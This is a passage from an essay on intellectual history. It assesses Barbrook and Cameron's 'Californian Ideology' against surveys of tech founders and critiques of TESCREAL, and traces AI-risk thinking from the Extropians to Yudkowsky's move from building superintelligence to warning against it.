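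The best first-hand observation behind the essay comes from London, where Cameron noticed that the programmers and designers he and Barbrook hoped to enrol opposed privatising the health service or the public utilities. Barbrook recalls that nearly all of London's internet pioneers read *The Guardian*, then a left-of-centre newspaper, and that as far as he knew his students all voted Labour. Yet Cameron found it very odd that the same people repeated free-market arguments from *Wired* when they talked about the internet.

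The label "libertarian" fits these Londoners poorly, because a libertarian also wants the state out of hospitals. They thought only that government should leave one new industry alone. They also reached this view without a Californian past, having neither been driven out of People's Park nor lived on Pentagon contracts. Either their position as skilled freelancers inclined them to it, or they picked it up from a magazine.

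Later fieldwork suggests that the ideas spread easily. Hepp and colleagues describe the work of the ethnographer Alice Marwick, who studied the rise of "Web 2.0", websites built around what their users post. She found an almost mythological trust in entrepreneurs, a do-it-yourself ethic and a belief that success reveals intelligence and drive. Marwick warns against tying these beliefs to the Bay Area and calls them a "global imaginary", a romantic picture of Silicon Valley that people elsewhere use to think about their own problems. Her research provides some of the observation that Barbrook and Cameron lacked. It also counts against Barbrook's insistence that this mixture of ideas could have arisen only in California, unless he means only that it started there.

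### What technology founders want from government

The most thorough test of the industry's politics came two decades after the essay. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed technology company founders and chief executives listed in the business database Crunchbase. They ran small trial surveys, registered their predictions, and then approached 4,245 people who had not taken part in the trials. Of these, 691 (16%) responded in the last week of February 2017. The researchers dropped 88 respondents who were neither American citizens nor residents. Most of the rest were millionaires, and the typical respondent ran a company of about 100 people. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

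The founders were mostly Democrats. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in the 2016 election and 9% Donald Trump. Most were willing to pay for the welfare state, with 82% favouring universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, and 83% favouring higher taxes on people who earn more than a million dollars a year. A majority wanted the federal government to spend more on the poor.

On regulation, the founders resembled Republican donors. About 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, a view shared by only about 30% of ordinary Democrats, according to Broockman and Malhotra's summary for Good Authority, *America's tech entrepreneurs are Democrats not libertarians* (2017). Among founders, 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of ordinary Democrats and 18% of Democratic donors. Seven in ten thought the government should not regulate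 Uber as strictly as taxis. A majority agreed that the government should regulate markets lightly and then redistribute the proceeds generously, and no other group in the study combined these views.

Broockman and colleagues also described a society in which the government provides only defence and police, and leaves people alone to earn whatever they can. About 24% of founders said they would like to live there, compared with 44% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans among the general public. In Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023), Malhotra writes that more than 75% of founders "explicitly rejected libertarian ideology", and calls their actual beliefs "liberal-tarianism". He reads a lot into one question, since a person can reject such an extreme society and still want much less government than there is now. The high figure for ordinary Democrats also raises some doubt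 about what people thought they were agreeing to. Still, very few founders in the trial surveys called themselves libertarians, and their views on tax and health care would be strange for a libertarian.

Broockman and colleagues think self-interest, the obvious explanation for an ideology critic, only partly accounts for founders' views. Employers gain from weak unions and easy dismissals, but founders were just as hostile to the regulation of industries other than their own. In a separate survey in March 2018, Stanford undergraduates studying computer science already held many of the founders' views, while those studying biology did not. Broockman and colleagues conclude that the industry attracts people who already admire markets and entrepreneurs. A Marxist might answer that computer science students at Stanford know they are likely to become employers, though they have not yet employed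 anyone. It is also hard to explain by self-interest alone why founders would vote to raise their own taxes.

The survey is a limited test of the essay. It under-represented companies that had closed, presumably because their founders no longer read the old email addresses. More importantly, it surveyed founders, while Barbrook and Cameron wrote mainly about the skilled employees and contractors whom founders hire.

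The survey also covers only early 2017, and more recent evidence consists mostly of election returns and journalism. Fortune (2025) described a stark divide between Silicon Valley's workers, many of them still liberal or progressive, and its founders, chief executives and investors, who were increasingly adopting conservative or libertarian views. Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, reported that almost seven in ten people in Silicon Valley had voted against Trump. An article in American Affairs disputes that there was a recent shift to the right, and cites the 2017 survey as evidence that the industry and the Democrats were always in tension. If so, some founders may have changed parties without changing their opinions, because regulation came to matter more to them than redistribution. A new survey with the same questions could settle this.

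### Which claims survive

Barbrook and Cameron's best-supported claim about the Californians is that they believed technology would liberate people. Rossetto made a version of that promise in his reply, and Kelly accepted optimism as part of the description. The claim that the Californians were technological determinists is harder to assess. Determinism is easy to find in the writers *Wired* admired, but the founders' survey did not cover it, and Rossetto's argument depends on what rich people decide to buy. The claim is accurate about how people wrote about the internet in 1995, but not necessarily about what programmers believed.

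The claim about the state has two parts that should be judged separately. Hostility to regulation looks durable, since it appears both in Cameron's London and among the founders of 2017, but hostility to taxes and public services appears in neither. A technology executive's opposition to a rule about software is therefore not enough to show that she is a libertarian, because the word also implies opposition to taxes and public services.

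The idea that free-market technologists see themselves as rebels also survives, with the communes as its main source in place of the student left.

The essay's history of public funding has held up well, and Pearce confirmed as an insider that people preferred not to dwell on it. The motive Barbrook and Cameron suggested for this reluctance has held up badly. In the longer version, they write that capitalists and well-paid workers were afraid to admit how much public funding their companies received, partly because this would justify higher taxes. But the founders of 2017 were asking for higher taxes. In one of the trial surveys, they were also more likely than the general public to name education, infrastructure and similar public goods as their priorities. Their views on unions and dismissal fit the other half of the charge better, since a founder can support generous public spending and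 still want her own employees to have little power over her.

The remaining claim is that the ideology serves a class of skilled workers and the companies that employ them. The companies clearly benefit from light regulation. The case is weaker for the workers, because a contractor without a union or job security gains less than the firm does when workers are easy to dismiss. Barbrook and Cameron would say that an ideology works by getting people to support arrangements that benefit others more. To show this, they would need evidence about what contractors believed, and the essay contains very little.

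### Machines and the virtual class

Barbrook and Cameron also predicted that technology can never remove the need for humans to invent, build and maintain machines. In the longer version, they make a similar claim about the virtual class, whose labour "cannot be deskilled or mechanised", and say this is why its members have so much control over their work. Neither claim would have seemed rash to many readers in 1995.

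Machines have since begun to invent, and an early example was in computing itself. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), by Fawzi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, describes AlphaTensor, a system that searched for faster ways to multiply tables of numbers. This operation takes up much of the computing in a modern AI system. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables using 47 multiplications, where the best earlier method needed 49. The saving applies only to arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1.

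People still chose the problem, turned it into a game the system could learn to play, and built the computers it ran on. Barbrook and Cameron could fairly call this a case of technology amplifying human labour. But nobody gave AlphaTensor the better method, which mathematicians had not found in more than fifty years.

Experiments of this kind cannot settle whether machines will *ever* do without people, and a faster way to multiply does not affect who builds or repairs chip factories. But much of the forecast's plausibility came from the idea that only humans can invent, which no longer holds.

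The statement about the virtual class is harder to defend, because it fails as soon as machines can do most of a programmer's job, even if not all of it. Since 2022, GitHub, which hosts software projects, has sold Copilot, an AI tool that writes code from plain-English descriptions. Much of the virtual class writes code for a living, so the mechanisation that Barbrook and Cameron ruled out is under way.

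Barbrook told Schneider that staff at some of the big game studios were forming unions because their jobs had become routine, and that they were starting to behave like the traditional working class. On his theory, a programmer whom a machine can replace has less reason to see herself as a future entrepreneur, and the Californian Ideology should lose part of its audience.

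## What critics mean when they extend the diagnosis to AI

Barbrook nonetheless thought in 2023 that crypto and AI were giving the Californian Ideology a new audience. Many other critics think that the people around AI share an ideology related in some way to the one he and Cameron described. They disagree, often without noticing, about what the relation is. They make four different claims, sometimes two or three of them in one article:

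- AI futurism is the Californian Ideology, and it never went away.
- AI futurism descends from the Californian Ideology, though it may have changed a great deal since.
- AI futurism is a different ideology, open to the same method of critique.
- AI futurism does the same social work, which means that it serves the same interests, whatever its believers think and wherever they got their beliefs.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. An engineer in Seoul may hold beliefs that suit her employer without ever having heard of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and the son of a *Wired* editor may spend his life trying to shut AI companies down.

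### The same ideology

To show that two groups share an ideology, a critic has to find most of the features that "The Californian Ideology" described in 1995 together in the same people. Optimism about technology is not enough, since many trade unionists and civil servants have shared it.

Schneider makes this claim most plainly, writing in his 2025 article that the ideology "returned, if it ever really left". His evidence is mostly that companies laid off the teams that dealt with harmful content and took on military contracts, citing competition with China. He describes a mood in Washington of waiting to see where technology and the market lead. This matches the determinism and the dislike of regulation that Barbrook and Cameron described. But Schneider's evidence concerns executives, investors and the Trump administration. He does not discuss the people who want AI slowed down or stopped,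 and he attributes the talk of cataclysm to the companies.

Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, update the essay piece by piece. In their account, the electronic agora turned into largely unregulated social media, and the electronic marketplace into an economy of platforms and surveillance. They call what is now beginning the "next phase of the Californian Ideology". They worry about gig work and data mining, so the chapter offers little support for applying the phrase to AI safety. They also trace what became of two hopes without showing that anybody still holds them. Someone who loved the idea of the agora in 1995 might detest Facebook for that reason.

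Barbrook's own remark about AI is one sentence long and does not mention the risk of catastrophe. Earlier in the same interview with Schneider, he said that self-driving cars were about as far as possible from the Californian Ideology, because only a big corporation could supply the computing power they need. He thought the ideology belonged to an earlier stage, when people are trying out a new technology and community activists mix with entrepreneurs. By that test, it would fit three friends building an app on somebody else's AI model, but not a company that trains such models in enormous data centres.

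Schneider asked whether the ideology wasn't a matter of presenting a big corporate project as something else. Barbrook replied that this was the "next step", and that Jeff Bezos had deliberately started Amazon in a garage. On this looser view, the big AI companies could count if they began as a few idealists in a room or still present themselves that way.

### Descent

A claim that one set of ideas descends from another needs evidence of who read whom, who belonged to which groups, and which ideas they kept. Resemblance is weaker evidence, because two people can take the same idea from a third or think of it independently. *Sociology and the Politics of AI* (2026) is unusually explicit about this limit. It discusses *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that predicted digital technology would let the rich escape the nation state, and describes its own method as "affinity-tracing rather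 than causal demonstration". It documents shared intellectual sources and shows that later institutions are consistent with them, but doesn't claim that the ideas caused the institutions. Many claims about the ancestry of AI futurism need the same caveat.

The best-known account of AI futurism's intellectual origins comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Modern cosmists hope that people will merge with their machines, upload their minds and spread through the universe.) In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres ask why so many researchers want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. They trace the values behind that goal to the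 Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, according to the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by influencing who had children.

Torres had already explained the idea in 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which describes the seven movements as a single entity that has existed since the late 1980s, with each new ideology growing out of earlier ones. Torres compares them to suburbs that have sprawled into each other until nobody can find the boundaries. Part of the evidence is that their memberships overlap. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both took part in the early Extropian movement. People like the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, connect the movements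 to eugenics.

Torres traces AI futurism to eugenics, and neither the communes nor *Wired* plays a part in that history. A reader could accept every link Torres draws and still not know whether AI futurism descends from the Californian Ideology. The Extropians connect the two stories, but they formed several years before Barbrook and Cameron wrote their essay. If the two sets of ideas are related, it seems more likely that they share an origin than that one produced the other.

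### A different ideology, the same method

Some writers nonetheless present TESCREAL as the successor to the Californian Ideology. Biały (2024), in *From Artificial Intelligence to the Stars*, says that people often associated Silicon Valley's leaders with the Californian Ideology a decade earlier, but that a "different ideological cocktail" now influences Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The two sets of ideas existed at the same time, so he can only be describing a change in their influence. His evidence includes the $160 million allocated to causes that effective altruists favoured, from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud.

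*What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) makes a similar argument in harsher language. It starts with SpaceX's sale of shares to the public in June 2026, which briefly made Musk a trillionaire. Much of the company's pitch to investors rested on the claim that AGI was close. Maréchal thinks the hype comes from TESCREAL beliefs, which she calls the "AI cult", and she pairs the cult with the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement with admirers in the technology industry. In a complaint that echoes the 1995 essay, she says politicians and journalists treat it as settled that AI will transform the world and that people can only adapt. But she also describes the believers as so excited by a posthuman future that they will go to extraordinary lengths to reach it, which is a poor description of people who campaign for a ban on AGI.

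*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) handles this difference better. It studies the language of AI executives and calls their outlook the techno-supremacy doctrine. The doctrine adds two claims to technological determinism, that change driven by technology is progress and that technology solves problems better than anything else. According to the study, longtermism can support or oppose this doctrine. Some longtermists criticise the industry because they fear extinction, while others argue that humanity's long-term future requires AGI.

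Barbrook has also suggested applying his method to a different ideology. In the interview with Schneider, he described a documentary about Shenzhen, the Chinese technology centre, that showed a quotation from Mao on a start-up's wall. He called this mixture of Maoism and start-up capitalism "the Shenzhen ideology". He said in Diggit Magazine's *Richard Barbrook on The Californian Ideology and the future* that he would name a similar text after Shenzhen if he wrote one today.

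A critic who applies the method to a new case has to show that the same people really do hold the beliefs together, and then connect the beliefs to those people's place in the economy. The critics of TESCREAL have done more of the first than the second. Barbrook complained to Schneider that none of the articles in a journal issue about his essay focused on class, though they readily discussed sexism and racism. He could say much the same about the TESCREAL critique, which is largely a history of ideas and of the people who passed them on.

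Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but says that the ideologies are no less important to the race to build AGI. Barbrook's deeper objection would be that this makes the Young Hegelians' mistake of supposing that ideas drive history.

### The same social work

Other critics focus less on what AI futurists believe than on who benefits. *Whose Singularity?* (Davis, 2021) calls the singularity the "guiding metaphysical desire" behind the push for general AI, and argues that developing AI helps make the business corporation the main authority in society. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) accuses the industry's "prophets" of claiming that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it.

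Only this kind of extension can easily include people who fear AI, since it does not require them to promise anybody liberation. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the possibility of extinction as a story the industry has imposed on everyone else. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on Gebru and Torres to argue that utopia and apocalypse belong together, and that the threat of apocalypse spurs people to build AGI before somebody else does.

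Wallens (2026) goes further in *Red Lines*, arguing that the warnings of chief executives and former employees look like a public service but conceal reactionary aims. Speakers can only conceal aims they have, so Wallens needs evidence of their motives as well as the effects of their warnings. She also needs separate evidence for each group, because a chief executive and a whistleblower who has quit may give the same warning with very different amounts of money at stake.

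If the claim is only about effects, a critic has to show, not just assume, that the companies do better with the warnings than without them. Biały suggests that TESCREAL may serve Silicon Valley's billionaires by promising that unrestricted technology can solve every human problem. Yet he has just explained that some of the same people call for a moratorium on AI research. If both a moratorium and unrestricted development would serve the billionaires, their interests can't explain why anyone chooses one over the other.

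### One label for Yudkowsky and Andreessen

The moratorium is also a problem for the acronym, because calling someone a TESCREAList doesn't indicate whether they support a pause. Brennan points out in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the term covers both Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky believes nobody at present could program an AGI that would not wipe out humanity, and he wants AI research paused indefinitely. Andreessen believes AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that people who delay it have blood on their hands.

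Torres answers in Truthdig that opponents can share premises. Both camps think advanced technology is the way to a magnificent future, but they disagree about whether AGI would bring it or ruin it. Brennan accepts a good deal of this. In Brennan's analogy, a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would be struck by how much they agree on, such as elections and equality before the law, and would need a term like "liberal democracy" to understand the quarrel. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan thinks the acronym can help outsiders who don't know that the two sides share these assumptions.

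Shared premises explain why people argue, but not why they take different sides. Another Torres article, Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, relates a common account of the 2023 power struggle at OpenAI, in which Altman leaned towards the accelerationists and three board members towards effective altruism. Altman lost his job and regained it, and the three lost their seats. The acronym leaves out what divided the two sides, which a historian of that week would need to know.

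Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats premises people argue over as beliefs they all hold. An effective altruist can worry about AI, for instance, without being a transhumanist. Torres has said that not every effective altruist is a TESCREAList, and that some care about neither AGI nor longtermism. But the Truthdig article on the acronym first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. By the second definition, someone who donates to a malaria charity and regularly attends a rationalist reading group could be a TESCREAList.

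In Brennan's view, Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. People who think AI might cause human extinction within thirty years worry about AI, while others worry more about climate change. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says a longtermist who thought nothing was more dangerous than climate change should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

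Brennan overstates the point by adding that philosophy has little to do with it. Values affect how large a risk has to be before someone will make sacrifices to avoid it, though they matter much less when the risk is large. A person who cares only about people now alive still has good reason to stop a machine that is likely to kill them. Torres rejects longtermism but, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres therefore wants much the same policy as Yudkowsky, despite considering Yudkowsky part of a dangerous ideology.

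### What the claims imply about danger

Some critics treat the ideology as a reason to dismiss the warnings. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a quarrel between researchers who study the harm AI does now, such as discrimination, and researchers who work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. It reports that some in the first group think TESCREAL's influence undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. But moral and intellectual legitimacy are different, because a movement could neglect the people AI already hurts and have eugenicists among its ancestors, and still be right that AI may kill everyone.

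If AI futurism were simply the Californian Ideology, people who write about AI would share the habits of *Wired*'s favourite authors, who expected too much of technology. A sensible reader would then trust their confidence less, whether they promised abundance or warned of doom. But this would be a rough guide at best, since Nicholas Negroponte and his admirers were right that the internet would become very important, though wrong about much of what it would do.

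A discredited source for the belief in AI risk matters most if the belief has no other source. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960, before the Extropians existed, that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. The same method can also be applied to the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, traces their language about end-times belief to theological and political writing of the early to mid-twentieth century. That origin doesn't show that Gebru and Torres are wrong either.

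Showing that a belief serves somebody's interests gives people a reason to check it. During the 1960 American election campaign, politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, a claim that helped arms manufacturers and John F. Kennedy. Soviet missiles were real and could destroy American cities, but satellite photographs showed that the gap did not exist. Asking only who benefited would not have shown which threat was real, because the answer was the same for both.

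### Who checks the facts

Barbrook and Cameron made this kind of check when they compared the story of heroic entrepreneurs with the record of public spending. Predictions about AI are harder to test because they concern the future, but they depend on claims people can examine now, such as claims about how quickly AI systems are improving and whether their makers can predict and correct the systems' behavior.

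Few of the critics who extend the diagnosis examine such claims. In *What Kind of World Is AI Building?*, de Kleijn and Fourmont-Fingal call AI less a technical system than an "ideological project" and say they see little point in arguing over whether it will bring profound social change. Maréchal describes the believers' ideas as "bonkers" and divorced from empirical reality. Until 2025 she thought debating such people was a waste of time. She changed her mind because they now have power, but their power has no bearing on whether they are right.

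Biały says AGI may never exist and describes most people who forecast it as having a quasi-religious faith. One of his examples is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who predicted in 2024 that AI would be doing the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Aschenbrenner based this prediction on a graph of past progress and gave a date, so anyone can check it. At the end of 2026, the prediction looks far less like faith than it did when Biały wrote.

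Adam Becker, a science journalist with a degree in physics, does argue about facts in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). The political scientist Henry Farrell, who admires the book, notes in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026) that it opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality. In his Lawfare review, Farrell says Becker finds a "sprawling and ill defined" ideology, drawn from analytic philosophy and science fiction, which promises that technology can cure everything. Becker replies that physical limits are real, and that people who admit them can see their political choices more clearly.

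His argument about Mars is a good example. If an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were about to hit the Earth, he writes, it would be better to stay here than to move to the Martian base that Musk wants. Most people on Earth would probably die, but without supplies from Earth everyone on Mars definitely would. Like Barbrook and Cameron, he compares a promise with what is known about its subject. But his argument does not show whether people could build a machine more intelligent than themselves, or whether they could control it. A dangerous machine might still be possible even if energy were limited and no one could leave the planet.

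Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, replied to Becker in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a review that the *Journal of Posthuman Studies* accepted that March. He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it.

The charge is weaker than it sounds. A government that does not believe a perpetual motion machine will work can still prosecute people for selling shares in it, because the buyers lose their money. Becker could likewise want to restrain companies that spend fortunes and harm people in pursuit of something impossible. But he could not consistently cite the danger of superintelligence itself as a reason for regulation. If Ćirković has described his position correctly, Becker owes readers an explanation.

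Much of the rest of the review is about Becker's own politics and funding. Ćirković, a transhumanist, is using ideology critique here too. He calls Becker a radical socialist, points out that a foundation with a billionaire's money supported his work, and says that "Californian ideological blinders" stop him from seeing transhumanism as an international movement.

Ćirković is no ally of Yudkowsky, though. He defends research on existential risk but dismisses the fear that AI will exterminate humanity as "unsupported nonsense". He argues that new forms of life need not wipe out old ones. Birds, for example, survived the spread of mammals. This argument at least addresses the subject, but it isn't reassuring. Humans have driven many species to extinction, so an optimist would have to show that coexistence is likely as well as possible.

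Gebru and Torres's most useful factual claim is about engineering rather than ancestry. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, because they know what it is supposed to do, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. They use this argument against AI companies. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, where the abstract accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of safety to evade accountability. If the engineering claim is correct, a company that promises "safe AGI" is promising something it cannot demonstrate. But the claim also gives people a reason to fear AGI, and someone who wants to ban it could make the same claim.

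## From the Extropians to AI safety

The claim of descent is the easiest of the four to check, because the people involved argued on public mailing lists whose archives survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who did as much as anyone to make people worry about AI, both belonged to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. It is less clear how many of the Extropians' beliefs they kept, and how many reached the people who learned from them.

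### Spontaneous order and boundless expansion

Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied at Oxford and moved to Los Angeles in the late 1980s to write a doctorate. The sociologist James Hughes (2002), a fellow transhumanist, reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that More took his new surname as a reminder to keep improving himself. In 1988 More and another student, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy*. The name means the opposite of entropy, which is the tendency of things to run down. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes in *The Extropian Creed* that they printed 50 copies of the first issue.

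Barbrook and Cameron cited the Extropians but missed an opportunity by not quoting them. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) listed five principles. The first, "Boundless Expansion", meant seeking an unlimited lifespan, expanding into the universe, and removing "political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits" on what people could become, which puts laws and diseases in the same category, as obstacles.

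The fifth principle was "Spontaneous Order", a phrase More took from the economist Friedrich Hayek. It means order that arises, as prices do, from many people's separate decisions without anyone planning it. More wrote that the free market embodied this principle, though no pure free market existed yet. He listed democracy with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism among the systems humanity was leaving behind, and expected power to eventually be spread among independent agents who would coordinate through the market.

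More (1991) had defended the idea more carefully five years earlier, in *Order Without Orderers*. He argued that transhumanists had a duty to consider what should constrain them, because they wanted to remake human beings with powerful technologies, and he offered spontaneous order as one constraint. More was already worried about how a project to transform humanity might go wrong, but he thought the danger came from planners.

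Most Extropians wanted to abolish the state rather than shrink it, according to the historians of political thought Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024). They wanted private firms to provide police, money and national defence. Morrow proposed a settlement in international waters, and others looked to space. Max More distrusted even libertarian parties because he disliked all formal politics. *Extropy* urged its readers to avoid paying "tax-extortion" whenever they could, as quoted in Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* The Extropians were libertarians in the full sense, unlike the technology founders of 2017, most of whom wanted to pay higher taxes. In an early 2002 poll of the Extropian list, 56% of respondents still called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

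The Extropians also had connections to the circle around *Wired*. More's reading list included a book by Gingrich's adviser Alvin Toffler, another by the LSD advocate Timothy Leary and, in a later version, *Out of Control* by *Wired*'s Kevin Kelly. A long article in *Wired* in 1994 made the group much better known. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the Extropians their most influential idea about AI, and the *Whole Earth Review*, a descendant of Stewart Brand's *Catalog*, printed it the same year. Vinge had first presented it at a NASA-sponsored symposium, so public money, which Barbrook and Cameron accused the Californians of forgetting, played a small part here too.

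Technological determinism fits the Extropians less well. Max More attacked the belief that an outside force, "whether God, State, or extraterrestrials", would deliver a better future. His own "dynamic optimism" required people to work for one. But he was inconsistent, because he also wrote as if history were already carrying humanity past democracy.

Max More accused environmentalists of hallucinating catastrophe and issuing "irresponsible doomsday predictions", and he trusted market prices to prevent shortages. He favoured developing powerful technologies carefully, but opposed letting the state decide what was safe. An Extropian who warned that a new machine would kill everyone unless governments stopped it would have sounded very much like the people More was attacking.

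### Cash without a government

The Extropians' most practical project was digital money. The programmer Hal Finney explained a system designed by the cryptographer David Chaum in *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*, published in *Extropy*'s tenth issue. When a customer withdraws a dollar, the bank takes it from her account and sends her a digital note, signed with a secret code so that nobody can forge it. Each note has a serial number, but a mathematical trick lets the customer change the number as she withdraws the note. When a shopkeeper deposits the note, the bank can check that the number hasn't been used before, but it can't tell who withdrew the note.

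Finney presented this as an alternative to privacy laws. He thought a government would exempt itself from such laws, and wrote that any limit on what private people did with information was something "Extropians will find unacceptable". Another contributor, Grant (1995), foresaw a struggle with the police and with national sovereignty over anonymous money in *Introduction to Digital Cash*. Nick Szabo, who also designed an early digital currency, wrote in the magazine that people would colonise space by first making Earth "a free and prosperous place" (quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *how extropian quest for digital cash secured our trips to the stars*). When bitcoin appeared in 2009, Finney was the first person to receive a payment in it.

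Finney's proposal fits the Californian Ideology almost completely, because a skilled programmer offers a technology that will settle a political question without legislation. But Finney did not think freedom was inevitable. He warned that computers would give governments more power "if nothing changes", and he wanted programmers to prevent this. Yudkowsky and his followers later took a similar attitude to AI, expecting a bad outcome unless a few technically able people acted in time.

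### The first critics

In *Escape Velocity* (1996), the cultural critic Mark Dery described a culture of people who hoped technology would free them from both their bodies and their social problems. He called this a "theology of the ejector seat". The roboticist Hans Moravec, who had given the main speech at the Extropians' first conference, seemed to fit this description. When Dery asked him what would happen to ordinary people once robots took over, Moravec replied that it hardly mattered, since they would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket".

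By then, Moravec had already forecast that machines would replace humanity, and he was content with the prospect. Some Extropians therefore expected much the same event that Yudkowsky later dreaded, but the two sides disagreed about whether it would be a loss.

Paulina Borsook, who had written for *Wired*, debated More on the magazine's website in 1996 and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. Her book *Cyberselfish* (2000) extended the complaint to "technolibertarians" across the industry, who in her view despised a government that had done a great deal for them. She is the closest of the early critics to Barbrook and Cameron. But she was describing the politics of high technology and had little reason to ask whether a superhuman machine was possible.

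In *One-Half of a Manifesto* (2000), the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attacked "cybernetic totalism", the belief that people are no more than patterns of information and that computers will soon overtake them. He objected that only hardware was improving quickly, while software was becoming slower and more bloated and still broke easily. He therefore doubted that it would produce a superior mind. This was a good argument in 2000, when programmers wrote software line by line. It is much weaker now, because engineers train AI systems on data instead of spelling out each step, and those systems write much of the industry's code.

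Barbrook returned to the subject in *Imaginary Futures* (2007), which begins with the 1964 New York World's Fair, where IBM presented its computers as forerunners of thinking machines. He argued that such displays distracted from the American military's uses of computers, and that the promised future had stayed the same for forty years without arriving. The argument about the unchanging future lost its force when the machines began to arrive. The argument about the military is more awkward for anyone who traces AI futurism to the Californian Ideology, because Barbrook's own history of the idea starts with a large corporation and the Cold War state rather than with the hippies.

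Hughes, too, criticized the singularitarians. In a draft of his history that he sent to the Extropian list in January 2002, he traced the singularity to the old religious longing for the end of the world and called it a "techno-Rapture". Yudkowsky (2002) replied the same week that people had always wanted to fly and had told stories about winged angels, but that this was no evidence against the Wright brothers. He argued that anyone who wanted to attribute belief in the singularity to religious feeling first had to show that the technical arguments for it failed.

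Hughes kept the comparison with the Rapture, but in the March version he conceded that the singularity differed from other beliefs about the end of the world in that its supporters had a rational, scientific argument based on measurable trends. He attributed only the idea's popularity to the appeal of apocalypse, which is a more modest and more plausible claim.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

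As a very young man, Yudkowsky wanted the singularity as soon as possible. "I have had it", he wrote in an early essay that Philosophy for Life quotes, before listing crack houses, dictatorships, torture chambers, disease and old age. About 150,000 people were dying every day, and he thought a greater intelligence could stop this. His essay was more concerned with relieving other people's suffering than More's principles were, since those were mostly about what an individual might become.

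In autobiographical essays in 2008, he explained that he had not been afraid of the machine because he had assumed that anything intelligent enough would work out what was right and then do it. He did fear nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, because it might produce devices that copied themselves until they had consumed the living world. In his reply to Hughes, he recalled having "the most worried outlook" of anyone in the Extropians' debate about this danger. But at the time he saw it as a reason to build a superhuman AI quickly, since the AI might arrive soon enough to prevent it.

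In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. The institute aimed to build an AI smarter than humans. By 2002 it was telling donors that funding work toward the singularity was the most effective way to do good with their money, and that such an AI could tackle cancer, AIDS and world hunger directly. Gleiberman (2023) quotes these appeals, which predate the term "effective altruism" by years, in *Effective Altruism*.

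The first change came in 2001 with *Creating Friendly AI*, a long technical document on how to design a machine that would keep the goal of helping people as it rewrote itself. By his own account, Yudkowsky began this work as a backup plan, in case intelligence did not lead to goodness by itself. He still meant to build the machine. When Hughes wrote that libertarians liked the singularity because it required no collective action, Yudkowsky objected that the institute's work was itself collective action.

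Over the next year or two, Yudkowsky concluded that intelligence is only the ability to reach goals, and that a machine could be extremely good at reaching goals that leave no room for people. If he was right, the project he had been promoting could have killed everyone. The institute stopped trying to bring the singularity closer and began working on how to survive it. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and later campaigned to stop the development of superhuman AI.

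In "Raised in Technophilia", one of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky describes growing up on the idea that engineers were the good guys and that frightened regulators stood in their way. He got much of this from Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which is also on More's reading list. So Yudkowsky started from something like the Extropian creed. His account of leaving it is about the design of minds and hardly mentions politics. He wrote it several years afterwards, but the documents of 2001 and 2002 are consistent with it.

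### Two papers from 2002

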